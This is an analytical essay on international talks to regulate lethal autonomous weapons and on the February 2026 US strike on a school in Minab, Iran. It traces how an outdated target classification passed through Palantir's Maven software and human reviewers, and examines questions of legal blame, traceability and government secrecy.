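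The chair explained that coverage depends on what a system can do, so the text may cover a weapon that can attack unaided even when its crew approves each shot.

The wording about components is also looser than before. The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), required a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components, whereas the adopted text requires only that they are "operating together". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that without the stricter phrase, sensors and analytical software might count as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they could feed information into one. States might then have to review that software's legality as they would a weapon's. The chair thought the new words meant the same as the old ones, so Sari's reading may not prevail.

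The text would probably still not apply to the car strike. But if the military connected the same phone-matching software to a drone that could attack by itself, the text might apply under Sari's reading.

The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the text. Governments and organisations had stated different aims before or during the meeting:

| State or organisation | What it wanted |
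|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on binding rules |
| United States and Israel | No commitment to binding rules |
| Russia | More discussion, no new restrictions, and freedom for each state to choose its own methods of human control |
| Türkiye | A framework of shared views that would not lead to a treaty |
| China | A mandate that every party could accept |
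| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support that built on the September text |
| ICRC | An immediate start to treaty negotiations |

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

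The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate to produce an instrument. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

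The mandate as reported covers the timetable but leaves open the legal form and who should answer for a wrongful death. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that existing humanitarian law still applies to these weapons. The expert group could restore the references to traceability before its mandate ends in 2028, but any one of the 128 parties could block this.

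## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during the school day, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The text that states agreed in Geneva would probably not have covered the attack, because a Tomahawk flies to a target that people have chosen. But software helped staff prepare the target list, people approved the school as a target, and almost nine months later no American official had publicly answered for the deaths.

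### How the school stayed on the target list

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which relies on unnamed officials who took part in the inquiry. The New Indian Express and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* repeat the same reporting, which they credit to Bloomberg, so they don't confirm it independently. The officials may have reasons for stressing some causes over others.

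The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. American intelligence had classified the site as a military compound, which was once correct. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an analysis of satellite images in which a wall between the school and the base first appears between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 the school seems to have had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The base was still less than 100 yards away.

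Some American analysts noticed the changes. Bloomberg reported in June that one had recorded them as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. That database still listed the school as an IRGC facility.

In the last days of February 2026, just after diplomatic talks collapsed, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. The IRGC's navy was a priority for US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification.

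Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs and lets users plan and coordinate an operation, from choosing targets to commanding forces. It is now used after the original intelligence is collected and before the later reviews. In earlier wars, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims, but with Maven much of this work took several minutes. The Minab site was a recommended target for the first day.

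According to The New Indian Express, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and confidence in the old classification stayed high throughout. No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site. Centcom's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners had decided not to involve it. The team's review had become routine in recent years but was not compulsory.

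The officials count two missiles at the school, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three on the compound. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* concludes that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the compound next door, which makes a stray missile an unlikely explanation. Death counts range from at least 156, according to the reporters interviewed in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), to at least 175, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026).

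| Step | Main public evidence |
|---|---|
| A wall separated the school from the base by 2016 | Satellite images |
| An analyst recorded the changes in 2019 | Press report |
| The old classification went into Maven | Unnamed officials |
| Preparing target lists took minutes instead of hours | Unnamed officials |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials |
| An American Tomahawk hit the school | Video, satellite images and missile fragments |
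| More than 150 people died | Iranian authorities, UN investigators and reporters; counts differ |

Outsiders can check what the site looked like and what hit it, but they have to take most of what happened inside the American targeting process on trust.

### What staff expected Maven to do

The officials say some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error.

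Both accounts can be true, because Palantir may have delivered what it had promised while Centcom staff relied on something it hadn't promised. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Several former senior military officials now work for Palantir, some of them in Centcom's headquarters, where they keep the software running. They were well placed to notice such a misunderstanding, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

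This differs from the usual kind of automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's wrong answer. Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone used Maven to check whether the site was still a military base. Staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning as confirmation because they wrongly believed a system was in place to warn them.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. If so, the check that staff imagined was technically possible, and somebody could have ordered it before the war. It might still have missed the school without access to the 2019 note or recent images.

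### What officials and investigators have said

Centcom said in its first statement that it was aware of reports of civilian harm and was looking into them (quoted in Bosch 2026, *Does international law still matter?*). An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch they were not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area, according to the group's March call to investigate the attack as a war crime. President Trump at one point blamed Iran without giving evidence. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

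The American finding first emerged through leaks. On 5 March Reuters reported that an initial military inquiry had found that US forces were likely responsible for the strike, as Stewart and Ali (2026) recall in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Six days later *The New York Times* reported the same preliminary conclusion. In *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026), Human Rights Watch treated the use of outdated data as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

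Officials with direct knowledge say that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Publicly, the Pentagon has said only that it is investigating. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom and ordered the inquiry, told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. He has also said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. That was probably true at Minab, but those humans were confident in a classification that was years out of date.

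On 14 July Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened in the strike. Jeremy Scahill, one of the reporters WBOI interviewed, recalls Trump saying at a G7 summit that he could put out a report the next day if he needed to, which would suggest that somebody could say what happened.

On 17 September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. On Minab, the mission found that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had achieved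 nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

A strike with guided missiles can be indiscriminate even if they hit the building their users chose, because an attacker who does not find out what a building is has not distinguished a school from a barracks. Rona (2026), a law professor, wrote in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

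In March, Rona's *The Iranian School Strike* separated the question of whether the strike broke the law of war from whether it was a war crime. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) also split their legal analysis for Just Security into two parts. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, published on 17 November, examines whether the strike violated the law of war. The second part, published the next day, examines American accountability for it.

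### Whether anyone deserves blame

The officials describe many small decisions that added up, rather than a single catastrophic one, and this is the best evidence for the gap view. Each reviewer could say that the database listed the target as a military site, that everyone else seemed confident, that Maven had raised no warning and that there were a thousand other targets to get through. If all these excuses are valid, nobody is to blame for a mistake that killed more than 150 people.

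But the same officials call the failures preventable, and even small faults count. The 2019 note is the most useful clue. It did not reach the targeting staff, much as Braham and van Hees's two friends did not meet because they went to different venues. Here, however, somebody ran the two systems and had about seven years to notice that corrections in one did not reach the other. Whoever was responsible for the connection may deserve blame, depending on what they knew and whether they had the money and authority to fix it.

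The reviewers' excuses are weaker than they first appear. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* points out that a commander who relies on intelligence services must still assess how reliable their information is. A reviewer with little time for each target could not have investigated the site's history, but could have asked when anyone had last looked at it. If that was more than ten years ago, the reviewer had reason to ask for a new image. A reviewer who saw a recent date because someone had renewed the entry without checking has a good excuse, unlike the person who renewed it.

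The officials and the UN mission disagree about the most important point, what people believed before the launch. According to the Iranian state-aligned daily Kayhan, the mission found that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly anyway. The officials report high confidence that the site was military. A reviewer who really was certain of this was careless at worst, since recklessness requires some awareness of the risk.

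Both accounts can be true if different people knew different things. The reviewers may have been certain about the school, while someone senior knew that the database contained many old entries and that staff were approving targets too fast to recheck them. That person would have knowingly accepted a risk of hitting civilian buildings without knowing which ones. No public evidence shows that anyone knew this, so a charge of recklessness against a particular officer remains unproven.

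The type of charge also matters. Kumar (2026) argues in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the strike may still be criminal if recklessness led to it. The blog post *minab revisited* (2026), from Lawyers, Guns & Money, argues that a charge under Article 92 of the American military code is more realistic. Prosecutors would have to prove that an officer had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. This charge would fit a reviewer who skipped a required check, but it would be harder to use against planners who left out the civilian-harm team, because that review was optional.

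The gap view therefore explains how people could approve the strike in good faith, although it does not show that all of them were blameless. It cannot explain the government's silence afterward, because the reviewers' uncertainty about what Maven did is no reason to withhold what investigators later found.

### How far investigators could trace the error

Minab supports the traceability view better than the al-Qaim strike, whose origins Centcom couldn't or wouldn't trace. After Minab, investigators could reportedly trace one wrong classification from an old database through Maven to the launch. They could also establish that an analyst had noticed the changes, and identify where the note went and which team never saw the file. They interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

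Some of what remains unexplained is rarely recorded. A log can show that an officer opened the Minab file in Maven and approved it, but not that the officer assumed the software had checked the date of the intelligence. Investigators would have to ask the officer, who might remember differently after learning that children had died. Training materials and messages between Centcom and Palantir would be better evidence of where the assumption came from.

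Investigators could also find the fault fairly easily, because anyone could compare the classification with satellite images. A wrong phone match, like the one in the invented car strike, would leave no visible evidence comparable to the school's painted walls. Tracing the Minab error is therefore weak evidence that investigators could trace a mistake about a person.

The officials say the report has been nearly complete for several months. According to the traceability view, good records make it possible to find the people responsible, and this may well have happened inside the Pentagon. But the view doesn't explain why the government has told the families and the public so little. Leaks are a poor substitute for official disclosure because outsiders can't question the officials or see which facts they left out.

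### What policy explains

Three decisions in Washington bear directly on the strike and its aftermath. The administration ordered a huge attack at short notice, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff, and officials have kept the findings secret.

The secrecy is the best-documented part of the accountability gap in this case. In July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand gave the administration a week to release the findings. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told some personnel of plans to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. This claim also comes from unnamed sources, and no final decision had been made. By then, 230 days had passed since the strike. The military announced its main findings 53 days after the Kunduz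 strike and 66 days after the Kabul strike.

The elections took place in early November. On 22 November the Russian site 72news.ru, summarising an article in *The Atlantic*, reported that the causes of the strike were still undisclosed. It added that, under a memo of 3 March, the Pentagon could help congressional delegations visit Centcom's region only with Hegseth's personal approval. The Pentagon refused Senator Chris Murphy's request to see the base in Qatar that houses Centcom's forward headquarters.

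Congress may force the Pentagon to hand over the report, but the draft House clause sets no fixed deadline. The Pentagon would have to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing, so the 30 days have not started, and officials could delay them indefinitely by not declaring the report final. A fixed date would be harder to evade, but the clause would still not require the Pentagon to give the report to the public or the families.

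The school strike also featured in an attempt to impeach Hegseth. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, which effectively killed it (CBS News, *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*). Hegseth said the articles attacked the chain of command and criminalised troops who carried out lawful orders (Parry, 2026, *Hegseth impeachment push*). But impeachment targets the civilian at the top, and asking a defence secretary why he cut the reviewers doesn't require charging a missile crew. The resolution was still a poor way to settle the matter, because its eight articles also covered the legality of the war, the boat strikes and the capture of Venezuela's president (CBS News, *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?*), so the vote was not a verdict on Minab.

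The US military dealt differently with the families of six American soldiers killed by an Iranian drone in Kuwait on 1 March, the same weekend as the Minab strike. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the Army briefed at least three of the families on its investigation in mid-November, and that one relative said her meeting lasted about three hours. Several relatives were angry at what they saw as a lack of accountability, and the Army has not published its report on that attack either, but the relatives it briefed could question a general. No comparable offer to the families in Minab has become public, and by October the US had announced no compensation for them.

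Policy explains the original error less well. The wall was up by 2016 and the analyst wrote the note in 2019, long before the 2025 staff cuts and the order for the attack. The outdated entry also went uncorrected while the Pentagon was building up civilian-harm mitigation. Lukas Filler, who attributes every such gap to an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, could answer that leaving two systems unconnected was negligent. That may be right, but he would have to show it, and a wrong entry can remain for years because nobody had the job of correcting it.

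No known order told staff to use Maven to check old intelligence. The software also made the ordered pace seem more feasible. If preparing a target list had still taken hours, commanders might have told the White House that they could not have 1,000 targets ready in days.

### The same strike without AI

If Centcom had used the same database without Maven, the old classification would almost certainly still have been wrong, because the entry was already out of date years before Maven became central to American operations.

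Whether the missiles would still have hit the school without AI is conjecture. Human planners can repeat an old mistake without AI, as they did in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to the American account. But staff might have looked at a recent image themselves if they had known that no software would check the intelligence.

Slower preparation might also have shortened the first day's list. If staff had prepared only 300 targets, the school would have been spared that day only if it had ranked below 300th. Its rank is not public, and the IRGC's navy was a high priority, so the school could easily have stayed on the list. A smaller attack might have left more time per target, but only if commanders had not also cut the time for review.

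### The same AI with a full review

If Centcom had kept Maven and the civilian-harm team had reviewed the site, it is unclear, according to the Los Angeles Times, whether this would have been enough to raise questions. The team's checks include mapping the civilian surroundings, estimating how many non-combatants are present and proposing less dangerous ways to attack. A reviewer with a recent image would probably have noticed the playground, but one with only the outdated imagery that reportedly contributed to the mistake might have seen a military compound, as everyone else did.

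The number of targets would also have been a problem. The figures below are invented and assume that each reviewer works 12 hours a day on 1,000 targets.

| Check | Ten reviewers | One reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Full review, two hours per target | 17 days | 167 days |
| Recent image and map of schools, ten minutes per target | 1.4 days | 14 days |

Even the original team of ten could not have fully reviewed every target in the few days available. It could have quickly checked them all and fully reviewed only the doubtful ones, but one person could do neither. Restoring the team would therefore have helped most if commanders had also let it remove targets it had no time to examine.

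A review could have saved lives even if it had shown only that there was a school beside the base, and everyone had still believed that the targeted building was military. Planners could then have attacked at night, a precaution that Amnesty International mentions for a school next to a military target. The missiles would have destroyed the same building when it was probably empty. This too is conjecture, since planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond and might have refused to delay one strike.

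Connecting the two intelligence systems requires less guesswork than either of these changes. If the 2019 note had appeared beside the site's classification, Maven would have held information contradicting the old label, and a hurried reviewer would have had a specific reason to stop. Someone would still have had to read the note and act on it.
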